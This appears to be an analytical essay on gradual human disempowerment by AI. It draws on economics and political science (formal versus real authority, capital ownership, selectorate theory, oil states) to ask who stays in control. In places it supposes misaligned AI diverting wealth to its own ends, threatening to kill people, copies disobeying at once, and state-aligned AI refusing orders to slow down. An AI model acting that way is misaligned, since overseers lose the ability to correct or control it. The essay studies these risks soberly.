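Kulveit's favourite example of formal authority without real authority is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. In the comments on *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he asked why anyone expects formal power to keep turning into real power, when so much in the United Kingdom happens in the name of His Majesty the King. He traces the tax authority back through a line of organisations to about the 13th century, when the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he now has hardly any say over the duties or the spending. Kulveit suggests that people could likewise collect an income from AI-run businesses on paper while having little influence over how it is used.

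Duvenaud draws the same comparison in his interview with 80,000 Hours, asking how kings who began with absolute power and owned everything could end up as figureheads who capture "only a very small surplus".

A commenter on Davidson's notes objected that kings lost their power through repeated, often violent conflict rather than a smooth drift. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne by accepting more restrictions, and then James II clashed with Parliament and lost the crown to a successor who gave up most of the royal powers. Later the American colonies won their independence by force, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that only after all this could Parliament get the remaining powers by asking politely, because kings wanted to keep their castles and their lives. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers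 in some countries followed by bloodless surrender in others, which looks much more like the traditional AI takeover story than like gradual disempowerment.

Charles I's defeat is a good objection to the idea that rulers would not notice they were losing control. He knew what he wanted and gave the orders, but he lost because he could not enforce them. His formal authority became empty only after others won a war against him. Later kings didn't fight, so the open contest was followed by a long period in which nobody needed one. With AI, the period without a contest could come first if rulers had no occasion to give an order that their systems would resist. They would then not find out whether they could enforce anything until they first tried.

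Kings also lost their power to other people, as Parliament and its ministers took over the decisions and the revenue. This shows that the head of an institution can become a figurehead, which is what Davidson needs to explain for presidents and chief executives. It doesn't show that AI would leave no human in charge, because that would also require AI to replace the ministers and the voters who can dismiss them.

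According to a further comment in the same exchange, medieval kings never had the power they claimed. They depended on landowners and nobles, who tolerated a king because his court settled their disputes and removed kings they disliked. As monarchs later gained real power, that reason for having a king disappeared. A ruler's formal authority may therefore outlast the need that created it, but not necessarily for long.

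The other comment is about persuasion, which the commenter who objected to the analogy thought more relevant. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the kings and aristocrats who read them sincerely came to believe that the people should have more power. AI systems that made the most engaging films and essays might similarly persuade people to give power to AI. The commenter doubted that this would work as well for AI. Louis XVI's court put up with Voltaire because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty, whereas groups on the human side could use AI too. Even if they paid for only 1% of all content, it might be about as engaging as the rest, and people would probably prefer it. This assumes that content stops getting much more engaging beyond a fairly low cost, which nobody has established.

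### Aligned to an institution, an office or a person

Whether someone passes the test will depend heavily on whom the AI systems obey. Calling the systems "aligned" doesn't specify this, because a government's AI could be aligned to the government as an institution, to an office such as the presidency, or to the person who is president.

An AI aligned to an institution pursues the institution's purposes and follows its rules. If the president orders something outside those rules, it refuses. This protects the country from a president who wants to become a dictator, but it also limits one who has noticed that the institution is going wrong. Unless some person or body can change the institution's purposes, nobody is in control, however well each system does its job. Greenblatt accepted that people would be in trouble if they aligned every AI, as closely as they could, to something like a non-profit's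 mission statement. He didn't expect them to do it, because whoever runs an organisation now would be giving up their own power, and he thought most people were too savvy for that. A company's stated purpose is also to benefit its shareholders, who are people and would not benefit from being disempowered.

Kulveit doubted that leaders have as much power to protect as this argument assumes. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers mostly serve the logic of the institutions they head, and get some power, money and status in return. He wrote that this bargain is largely subconscious, so leaders sincerely believe that what suits the institution is best. Such a leader might align the AI to the institution without feeling any loss. Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree more about present-day leaders than about AI, and both relied on impressions.

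An AI aligned to an office obeys whoever holds it. If the office is the presidency, each president controls the AI until the next one takes over, and voters keep some influence over who that is. But after a disputed election, the AI would need some way to tell which claimant is president, and whoever sets that rule could decide the dispute. Aghion and Tirole mention impeachment as a case where people hand authority to a president and can take it back, though with great difficulty. With AI that obeys the office, impeachment works only if the AI recognises the result.

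An AI aligned to a person obeys that person whether or not they hold any office. Having such an AI is the surest way for someone to pass all three parts of the test, because the same system can inform them and carry out their orders. It also makes them very hard to remove. Kulveit's impression is that today's AI systems are not aligned to individuals and that nobody is seriously trying to align them that way.

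People who seem to be in control may also be obeying a party they never intended to obey. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to argue that an AI system that selects the options managers choose from can have real authority even when the managers make the final decision. Companies that buy such a system can change its instructions but not the values the vendor trained into it, an arrangement Park calls stacked delegation.

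Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, gave AI models 20 either-or decisions and pressed them to change their recommendations. Meta's Llama model was substantially less able to switch after the vendor's alignment training than before it, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. Park also had the models rank groups with a stake in a decision, and found that the training changed which groups they favoured instead of making them neutral. The scenarios were invented, and no one outside the vendors can compare the commercial models with their untrained versions. The rigidity may be desirable, since the same limits stop a system from recommending harmful things. But a head of state who used a purchased model as an adviser would get advice within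 limits that someone else had set.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* makes the broader claim that an AI agent with no ambitions of its own is a "perfect instrument" for whoever controls its design. The most important design choices are the agent's objective, the actions it may take, and the data it uses to determine its own authority. Human subordinates spread power because they delay and pursue their own plans. Replacing them with obedient machines moves that power to the people who configure the machines, who may not be the people who officially give the orders.

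### When delegating increases control

Davidson thinks that delegating to aligned AI can increase people's control, and he compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he is plainly right that a person who delegates can get what he wants far more often. The ruler with the well-matched AI gets $0.86B$ by delegating and $0.05B$ without it, even though he decides almost nothing himself when he delegates.

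A ten-year-old with good guardians is much better off than one who makes every decision alone, but is still not in control. A person's payoff measures how well the outcome matches what they want, while control also requires the outcome to change when what they want changes. This difference can't be observed as long as the AI's aims and the person's agree. When the person changes their mind, an AI that is aligned to them follows, while one that merely shared their earlier goals keeps pursuing those goals.

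Greenblatt made a similar but simpler point, that letting AI make the decisions is fine and what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. By that standard, the king's delegation to the crown's revenue service has clearly failed, because the service collects the money very competently but he cannot spend it.

Davidson's claim holds if the AI keeps following the person's wishes as they change, the person can verify that it does, and they can take back control of the decisions without losses they would find unacceptable. The first condition is what it means for the AI to be aligned to that person. The second is hard to meet if, as Krueger predicts, checks remain burdensome.

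Taking decisions back can become harder without anyone choosing that. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets the agent act without asking but can stop a project afterwards at some loss to herself. She steps in only when leaving the project alone would lose her more. Suppose that stepping in loses her 10, and each of 20 delegated projects loses her 3 compared with what she would have chosen. It makes sense for her to leave each one alone, but she ends up 60 worse off. A single order changing how the agent chooses all 20 would have been worth giving even if it lost her 10, but she would have to see the losses together to know that. If her staff had meanwhile forgotten how to do the work, stepping in might lose her 100 instead of 10, and then even that order would not be worth giving.

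## Owners of capital as the people left in control

Greenblatt's standard for control was who ultimately gets to spend the profits. By that standard, the obvious candidates to remain in control are the people who own capital. Capital is anything other than human labour that earns income, such as data centres, factories, land, patents and shares in companies. Its owners don't need a job or a public office to keep collecting income after AI has taken over the work.

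### Where the income would go

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson's argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI does nearly all the work, so people no longer earn wages.
2. All income then goes to whoever owns capital, and humans own it.
3. Superhuman AI can invest the income for its owners, unless misaligned systems sabotage them.
4. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages might fall to subsistence, which for an AI is the price of the computing power it runs on. People can quickly build more computers and run more copies, all competing for the same work.
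5. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

He concludes that a small fraction of humans would hold most economic power, but that humans would still have much more money than AI. He also doubts that competition would make AI systems into owners, since people can compete by letting AI make money for them without supervision and still keep the profits.

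Two centuries of machinery have not abolished wages, but *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why full automation would be different. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As owners accumulated more tools, each tool earned less and workers became more valuable, so the owners' share of income in rich countries stayed between 20% and 40% for most of modern history. Once robots can swing the hammers, extra hammers stay useful and the owners' share rises towards 100%. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

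Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves a similar result in a formal model. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

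$$Y = A\,(Q + H).$$

Workers earn $AH$, the value of the computing power they save, where $H$ is the computing power needed to replicate their work and $A$ is the output from each unit of computing power. Their share of output is $H/(Q+H)$, where $Q$ is the computing power available. That share approaches zero as $Q$ grows, because $H$ has a ceiling.

In this model, workers as a group still earn at least as much in wages as they did before AI, since otherwise they could do better by setting up a zone without it. Restrepo notes that this reasoning fails if people and AI also compete for other scarce resources, although he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe depends on such competition.

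Labour's share could also take a long time to disappear. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second and that of all the economy's computers at about $10^{21}$. At the lower figure, eight billion brains have a combined computing power of $8\times10^{25}$ operations per second. The world's computing power would have to grow about eight-million-fold before labour's share would necessarily fall below 1%, unless AI can do the work with much less computing power than a brain uses.

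Trammell has since qualified his argument. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls it "too quick" to conclude that machine owners would collect nearly all income, because some goods are "human-intrinsic". He and the economist Alex Imas discuss such goods in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview about the "relational sector", where customers pay partly because a human was involved, as they might for live music. If people spent a growing share of their income on such things, workers would keep a substantial share of income, and economic power would be spread more widely than ownership. But this would help workers only as long as the buyers were humans who cared about human company.

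### How many people own it

"Humans own the capital" is true, but most humans own very little of it. According to Trammell, American households' holdings of listed shares in 2023 broke down as follows:

| Households by wealth | Share of stocks owned |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

The top tenth therefore owned 93%. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, and about a quarter had no net wealth. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which contribute nothing to making chips or robots. The starting point is often worse in other countries. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones by putting underused workers to better use, and Trammell expects this to slow or stop once labour no longer matters.

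Ordinary savers also cannot invest directly in some of the fastest-growing companies. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently. Trammell notes that an American with a workplace pension cannot buy directly into a private AI company, but the sultan of Oman can. Listed companies such as Microsoft own parts of private ones, which gives small investors some access. AI might also make it easier to pool small savings or value unusual companies. But if a few people had nearly all the wealth, companies would have little reason to list their shares to reach everyone else's savings.

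Money would also buy more than it does now. A rich investor today may struggle to recognise talented people, and the best of them may not want to work for pay. If AI does the work, the investor can pay to run a thousand copies of the best AI researcher.

Some writers expect wealth shares to stay fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the argument that everyone would have about equally good AI investment advice and earn about the same return, and nobody could move up any longer by working or starting a company. Trammell thinks the rich would pull further ahead, because they would still save a larger share of their income and get into investments that are closed to others.

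Losing one's savings would also become much more serious. Someone who goes bankrupt today can usually earn a living and save again. Trammell argues that in an automated economy, a family that spent its fortune could hardly ever recover, so he expects owners to set up trusts that stop their heirs from spending it. If 2% of owning families lost everything each year and none recovered, only about 36% would still own anything after 50 years. Other owners would get the money, so the human share of wealth would stay the same, but fewer people would hold it.

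Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but extreme version of this, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions.

### The aristocrats' precedent

Owning most capital at the start of an economic revolution does not guarantee owning most of it at the end. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) compares today's owners with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Landowners had most of the capital and controlled politics, and the new industries needed huge investments, yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy had become a minor player, often without violence. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy could see what was happening but mostly didn't share in the new wealth.

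Beren argues that today's owners could fail for similar reasons. Factories were a new kind of capital, with higher returns than land, and most of the gains went to new companies. AI may create new kinds too, and existing owners may be slow to understand them. Even now, nobody can guard against this by buying a little of everything. Index funds leave out most start-ups, and a successful young company may grow from its own profits without needing outside investors.

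Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of something new. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus as rent. He didn't know what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the gain. Beren expects independent AI agents to benefit in the same way, because the people lending them capital won't know how much it is worth to the agents. If the original owners lose 1% of their share to new owners in each round of growth, they will hold half the economy after about 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of the new value. If they kept half in each round, their share would fall below 1% after seven rounds.

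The aristocrats, however, lost their position to other people. The precedent shows that one class of owners can replace another, so today's shareholders could be replaced too, but humans still owned all the capital afterwards. The leak Beren describes reduces the human share only if AI systems can keep what leaks to them.

Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act for themselves rather than for people. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, hostile humans or a slow increase in autonomy. Other people may give AIs property on purpose. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host and Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, discuss why people might make AIs with property rights and whether human property would survive. Kulveit or one of his co-authors, commenting under Trammell's essay, found Beren convincing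 and predicted that the human share of capital would go to roughly zero.

Wealth could stop serving humans even if AI systems did not legally own it. Davidson mentions a second possibility, in which imperfectly aligned systems make more and more decisions about production and spending on people's behalf but represent them badly. The accounts would still be in human names. Wealth that serves no human therefore includes what AI systems own and what they spend on their own ends while nominally working for someone.

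### Copying the winning strategy

The best general reason to expect humans to keep their share is the strategy-stealing assumption, which Paul Christiano discussed in 2019. It borrows from a proof about certain games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. The assumption is that the contest for influence over the future works in a roughly similar way. If an AI with 1% of the world's resources has a plan for gaining more influence, humans with the other 99% can have their own AI systems follow the same plan, and so keep about 99% on average. Greenblatt's argument about owners with AI representatives relied on this reasoning.

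The plan has to work for people who don't yet know exactly what they want, so they need influence they can use for any purpose later. Money is flexible in this way, which makes the assumption more plausible for investment than for most other things.

Christiano also discussed how the assumption could fail, most importantly if alignment is unsolved. An AI that works for itself can use all its intelligence to pursue its goals, and people cannot copy that if their own systems don't really work for them. Some strategies are also easier for AI than for humans. For example, a misaligned AI could threaten to kill people, who may have no equivalent threat if the AI has copies in many places.

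People may also choose not to copy a strategy that would work. An owner may want to understand each investment and be able to stop it, or may stop caring about the distant future. Krueger's Team B accepted a limit of this kind. Others can't copy the strategy at all. If a saver's pension fund cannot buy into private companies, the saver cannot copy an investor who puts everything into them, however good the saver's AI adviser is. The assumption could hold for a few hundred billionaires and fail for almost everyone else, which would concentrate power rather than end human control.

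### How a gap in growth adds up

A simple calculation shows how much these failures matter. Suppose that humans start with 99% of all wealth and it grows by 20% a year, while the other 1% serves no human and grows by 25%. The two are equal after $t$ years, when $99 \times 1.20^t = 1.25^t$, so

$$t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.25/1.20)} \approx 113.$$

If non-human wealth grows by 30% a year, it equals human wealth after about 57 years. If it grows only one percentage point faster than human wealth, that takes about 554 years. The initial share makes less difference. Starting non-human wealth at 0.1% of the total instead of 1% would delay equality by about 56 years at the 25% rate.

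The gap has to last, though, and it has to affect every human owner. The table varies the example.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Human wealth grows 20% a year, other wealth 25% | Equal after about 113 years |
| Human wealth grows 20% a year, other wealth 30% | Equal after about 57 years |
| Other wealth grows 30% for ten years, then 20% like human wealth | Humans keep about 97.8% |
| Both earn 25%, but humans spend a fifth of their first year's income and the same sum every year after | Human share settles near 98.8% |
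| A tenth of human wealth grows 25%, the rest 20%, other wealth 25% | Human share never falls below about 90.8% |

The last row matters most to the sceptics' argument. If some human owners can keep their wealth growing as fast as the rest, humans' total share cannot fall below the share those owners maintain, though most people's share can still shrink to almost nothing. Anyone who thinks humans would lose everything has to explain why even the most patient and best-advised owners would fall behind.

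Greater intelligence alone would not shrink the owners' share of wealth, because they can use equally intelligent AI if it is aligned. A temporary lead, such as the early growth of a new industry, also matters little if owners catch up. Spending could make a lasting difference, since AI may not need to consume anything. If humans always spent a fifth of a 25% return, their wealth would grow by 20%, as in the first row. But very rich people can live in luxury on a tiny part of their income, and in the fourth row fixed spending has hardly any long-term effect. Owners could lose their share this way only if they kept spending more as they became richer, or left their fortunes to heirs who did.

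A second possible cause is the burden of supervising AI. If humans have to check each new generation of systems for years before trusting it, as Krueger expects, their investments will always grow more slowly than those of systems that check nothing. Misalignment that diverts a constant fraction of the returns would have the same lasting effect. If alignment is mostly a one-time effort, as Greenblatt thinks, the gap would be temporary, so the disagreement between Krueger and Greenblatt also applies to the wealth example.

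Taxes could close the gap. A 20% tax on the returns of the faster-growing wealth would reduce its growth from 25% to 20%, and a tax of one third would reduce it from 30% to 20%. Both are well below the rate of over 50% that Davidson suggests for AI wages. But Trammell points out that capital can move to escape taxes, and that full automation makes this easier because robot factories can go to places without skilled workers, perhaps even to international waters or space. If all new investment went to a low-tax country instead of a high-tax one, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after around a decade when capital earns 5% a year, and after one year when it earns 100%. Governments would also have to identify the wealth that serves no human, which is hard if it is in human accounts.

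The calculation doesn't measure living standards. When the two shares become equal after 113 years, human wealth in the first row has grown about 800-million-fold. Beren expects that nearly all humans could live in great abundance even as their share shrinks towards zero. But it seems very unlikely that either kind of wealth could grow this fast for so long without running short of land, energy or materials. After that, further growth would mean taking resources from someone else, and a small share might not protect its owners.

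### Whether shareholders control companies

Shareholders often have little influence over the companies they own, although the argument so far has treated owning capital as controlling it. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership and control of large American corporations had separated because shareholders had become so numerous and scattered that managers could mostly run the companies as they liked. Beren makes the same point about AI. Investors with small stakes in many companies have little reason to study any one of them, and managers know far more about the business. In his view, ownership mostly protects investors from the worst abuses.

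He expects the problem to become worse when AI runs companies, because AI managers would be faster, better informed and better at coordinating with each other than the humans who nominally oversee them. Humans might lose practical control well before they lose ownership. Investors might encourage this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that investors will ask why they should fund people when fully automated companies offer better returns. Each investor's choice would be sensible on its own, but together these choices would remove the employees and human managers who could have objected to how the companies were run.

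AI could also help shareholders. Someone with shares in 500 companies has no time to read their accounts, but an AI adviser could read all of them, vote at every meeting and warn the owner about bad managers. An AI manager that was aligned to the shareholders would have none of the private ambitions that worried Berle and Means. But the adviser would still have only the information that the companies released. Trammell notes that much of a modern company's value is in technology that loses value if others learn about it, so companies have good reasons to keep their secrets.

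Scattered shareholders are therefore in a much weaker position than a founder who has a majority stake or special voting rights and can inspect anything and dismiss anyone. By the previous section's test of control, the founder can find out which order is worth giving, while a small shareholder usually cannot. This again favours a few owners over the many people who own shares through a pension fund.

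### What has to hold for ownership to mean anything

Kulveit makes a more basic objection to the economists' models. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, which criticises Trammell's essay as an example, he argues that they take for granted much of what AI could change. Most models treat only humans as consumers, so they leave out AI systems that own capital and spend it on their own goals. They also separate capital, which people own, from labour, which nobody can own. AI systems could be both, because people can buy and copy them like machines, and they can learn and make decisions like workers.

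He compares the effect to betting on ten assumptions in a row. If each is 60% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.6%. The figures are illustrative, and the assumptions probably aren't independent, because a world in which AI could own property would also be more likely to have AI consumers. But they show why a valid proof, such as Restrepo's, is weaker evidence about the future than it may seem.

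The most important assumption for owners is that their property is secure. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, Duvenaud thinks property rights are among the things that could erode. Kulveit points out that owning something often means having an entry in a database run by a company or the state. The entry has value because the state has the force to defend it, can detect violations and chooses to act on them. A government that no longer wanted to protect the owner's rights could stop enforcing them or seize the assets, and no market strategy from the owner's AI investment adviser could prevent it.

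## State officials as the people left in control

If owners keep their property only as long as the state is willing to defend it, the people who run the state may hold power more securely than the owners do. These officials include presidents, party leaders, senior ministers and generals, whose orders the courts, tax offices and armed forces carry out.

### Why the state matters more when capital earns the income

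A government can tax a nurse's wages, but it can't seize her skills and collect the income without her. If it taxes her too heavily, she may work less or emigrate. It can, however, seize a data centre and keep earning from it, as long as it also gets the software and something or someone to run it. Trammell expects owners to send new investment wherever taxes are low, but they can't move a finished building. Automation would therefore shift income from skills, which nobody can confiscate, to property that whoever commands the police can seize.

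Most people would also come to depend on the state for their income. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025). Most of the rest came from people's wages and spending. If wages disappeared, governments would have to tax capital instead, and officials would in effect set the income of anyone who owned no capital.

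Governments may also have a stronger reason to take control of AI than they had with industry. Carvalho notes that industry was essential to national security only during major wars, when states nationalised or took control of factories. AI has obvious military uses in peacetime too.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Even a president with these powers can't use them alone. Soldiers, judges and tax collectors have to cooperate, and a rival must not find enough support to take over. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues (2003) set out a theory of how many people a leader has to satisfy. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, and describe any political system by two numbers. The selectorate, $S$, is the number of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, $W$, is the smallest number of them whose support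 keeps the leader in power. In a country with a directly elected president, $S$ is roughly all adults and $W$ is about half of them. Under a military junta, both numbers are far smaller.

Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the people they choose, or with public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a leader with \$1,000, which would buy a public good worth \$20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can give them \$100 each, and they will prefer the cash. With 100 supporters, each would get only \$10, so they will prefer the public good. Because secure property rights count as a public good in this theory, a ruler with few supporters has little reason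 to protect anyone else's property.

Supporters must also consider what would happen to them under a rival. A new leader often replaces the people who helped him into office with people he likes better. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the rival's coalition is $W/S$. If $W$ is small and $S$ is large, a defector will probably be dropped, so supporters stay loyal for smaller rewards. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold high office in Russia. The communists opened it in principle to everyone, so Stalin's officials knew he could replace any of them from an enormous pool.

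### From 10,000 supporters to 100

Suppose that a ruler has a budget of 1 billion a year and a selectorate of 1,000,000, and needs the support of 10,000 officers and officials. AI then takes over most of their work, and the ruler can manage with 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, let supporters care only about money and let the ruler pay them only in cash. The model then implies that the ruler has to pay them a yearly total of

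$$m = R\,\frac{1-\delta}{1-\delta\,W/S},$$

where $R$ is the budget and $\delta$ measures how much supporters value next year's money compared with this year's. The table uses $\delta = 0.9$, so that 100 next year is worth 90 now. A rival can promise to share out the whole budget in the first year, but after that a defector has only the $W/S$ chance of further payments. The ruler has to pay just enough each year to make staying equally attractive.

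| Supporters needed | Most a rival could offer each one | Chance of a place in the rival's coalition | What the ruler has to pay each one a year | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 364 | 182 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 10,091 | 101 million |
| 100 | 10 million | 0.01% | about 1 million | 100 million |

Automation makes each remaining supporter about a hundred times richer but saves the ruler less than 1 million a year. A rival could now also offer each supporter a hundred times as much, so the ruler has to pay each one that much more to keep them loyal.

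People outside the coalition lose much more, because they benefit only from public goods. With 10,000 supporters, the ruler would do better to spend the budget on schools and courts if these were worth more than 100,000 to each supporter. With 100 supporters, that threshold rises to 10 million each, so outsiders could expect almost nothing.

The 10,000 also have reason to resist before the ruler cuts their number to 100. If each had an equal chance of staying, they could expect 1% of about 1 million, or roughly 10,000 a year, which is slightly less than they already get for certain. The ruler would do better to promise 100 of them their places in advance. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) supports this with models in which an autocrat has to concede more when all supporters are equally unsure of their position, and survives more easily when some feel much safer than others.

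The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects to the theory's account of loyalty, arguing that senior figures in a small coalition usually have some power of their own and wouldn't lose everything if the ruler fell. They may therefore be more willing to defect than $W/S$ suggests. But an official whose independence comes from being good at the job would lose much of that independence once an AI system did the job equally well.

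In an elected government, the voting rules determine $W$, and automating the civil service doesn't change them. To stay in power without winning, a leader would have to ignore an election, which today requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. In *When We Are No Longer Needed*, Von Knebel (2025) attributes the spread of voting rights to elites' need for workers and soldiers, much as Tilly does. Following the political scientist Robert Dahl, he adds that democracy lasts when the powerful would lose less by tolerating their opponents than by suppressing them. Automated policing would make suppression easier, and greater inequality would give the rich more to lose from an election.

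### When the ruler needs nobody

A ruler who needed only one supporter would still have to pay that person about 100 million a year, because a rival could offer the same person the whole budget. A ruler who needed no supporters would not have to pay anyone and could keep the whole budget. In the model, a ruler falls only if fewer than $W$ supporters stay loyal, which can't happen when $W$ is zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power, because even dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them.

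The theory deals only with whether people stay loyal. A ruler without human supporters depends entirely on machines obeying, and money and threats may not work on a machine that disobeys. Human plotters have trouble trusting each other. If 51 officers plan a coup and each has a 5% chance of informing on the others, the plan stays secret only about 7% of the time. Copies of one AI system may share the same flaw, in which case they could all disobey at once without first agreeing to.

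In practice, $W$ would probably not reach zero, because somebody would be able to change the machines' instructions, repair them or cut off their supply of chips. If 100 engineers could do this, they would be the 100 supporters in the example, however low their rank. Foreigners might also gain some of this power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because hackers and increasingly capable AI agents can attack them from abroad. A ruler who replaces officers with software would be more exposed to such attacks but less exposed to a coup.

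### What oil states show

Rentier states get most of their income from oil, gas or minerals instead of from taxing their people. They are the closest parallel to a government that no longer needs its people's work, which is why much of the forecast about AI relies on them. The political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule across 113 states from 1971 to 1997, and not only in the Middle East.

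Comparisons between countries can mislead, because a country that depends on oil may differ from others in its history and institutions. Causation may also run the other way. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises work by the economists Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries depend on resources.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid both problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time, so that lasting differences between countries could not affect the result. One of their measures was the share of government revenue that came from oil, gas and minerals. They found that countries did not become less democratic when they came to depend more on resources, and that their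 transitions away from authoritarian rule were no less complete.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, objected that Haber and Menaldo had assumed that the relationship between oil and democracy stayed the same for two centuries. They argued that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in oil-producing countries took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, oil makes a government independent of its people only when the government controls the money from it.

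Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2010), in *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, studied how long individual leaders, rather than whole political systems, stayed in power. They measured coalition size with an index based on how each country chose its leader. For leaders with small coalitions, extra non-tax revenue worth 10% of the economy roughly halved the risk of losing power. The same amount of extra oil income reduced it by about 20%, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once foreign aid was also accounted for. For leaders with large coalitions, none of this income made a detectable difference.

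They explain this with what they call coordination goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. These help people organise a revolt, but they also help people work productively, so a ruler who lives on taxes loses revenue by suppressing these goods. If censorship reduced what people produce by 10%, a government that got all its revenue from taxing that work would lose 10% of its income, while one that got a tenth of its revenue that way would lose 1%.

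Brausmann and Grieg studied resource discoveries, which are less closely tied to a country's existing politics than its dependence on exports is. Their data on more than 500 leaders also indicate that discoveries help incumbents stay in power. They argue this is because a ruler can spend the new wealth on military strength, which leads opponents to put off attacking.

There is stronger evidence that resource income keeps existing autocrats in power than that it turns democracies into autocracies. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved over \$300,000 per person in a public fund.

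### How far AI income resembles oil income

Drago and Laine call the AI version of this problem the intelligence curse. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect governments and companies to invest less in people once AI earns the money. They add that a government that taxed AI firms to support its citizens could fall behind competing states that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for workers led autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in schooling and the rule of law, and that this investment helped to bring about democracy two generations later.

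Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the effect of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and rulers still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. AI can take over those jobs too and won't run out. But every ruler of an oil state has still needed thousands of officials, so estimates based on those countries can't show what happens when a ruler can do without people altogether.

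AI income also belongs, for now, mostly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. On Andersen and Ross's account, it would strengthen rulers only after the state had found a way to collect it. *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* describes a common view that a ruler's freedom to decide who gets the money is crucial. A president would have much less of that freedom if a legislature voted on how to spend AI taxes than if the money went into a personal fund.

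The number of supporters a ruler needs doesn't fully explain how well the ruler provides for the population either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above \$8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country from the 1970s until at least 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine discuss, attribute welfare spending in states like Oman to a credible threat of revolt.

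Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect nearly all threats early and put down an uprising with drones. If they are right, automation would remove the pressure that made Oman different. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to escape the curse. Their conclusion fits the Norwegian case and the finding on coalition size. It also suggests that officials in an established democracy would have to break its institutions before they could rule as the 100-supporter example describes.

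### Officials who serve the state

Officials may not be able to use the state for their own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states could become "self-serving entities" that pursue their own survival and power, while the people at the top do whatever that requires. Countries that keep humans in charge of defence or economic planning may lose ground to those that don't, and leaders who fear this may keep automating even if they would rather stop. An AI system aligned to the state as an institution might also refuse an order to slow down.

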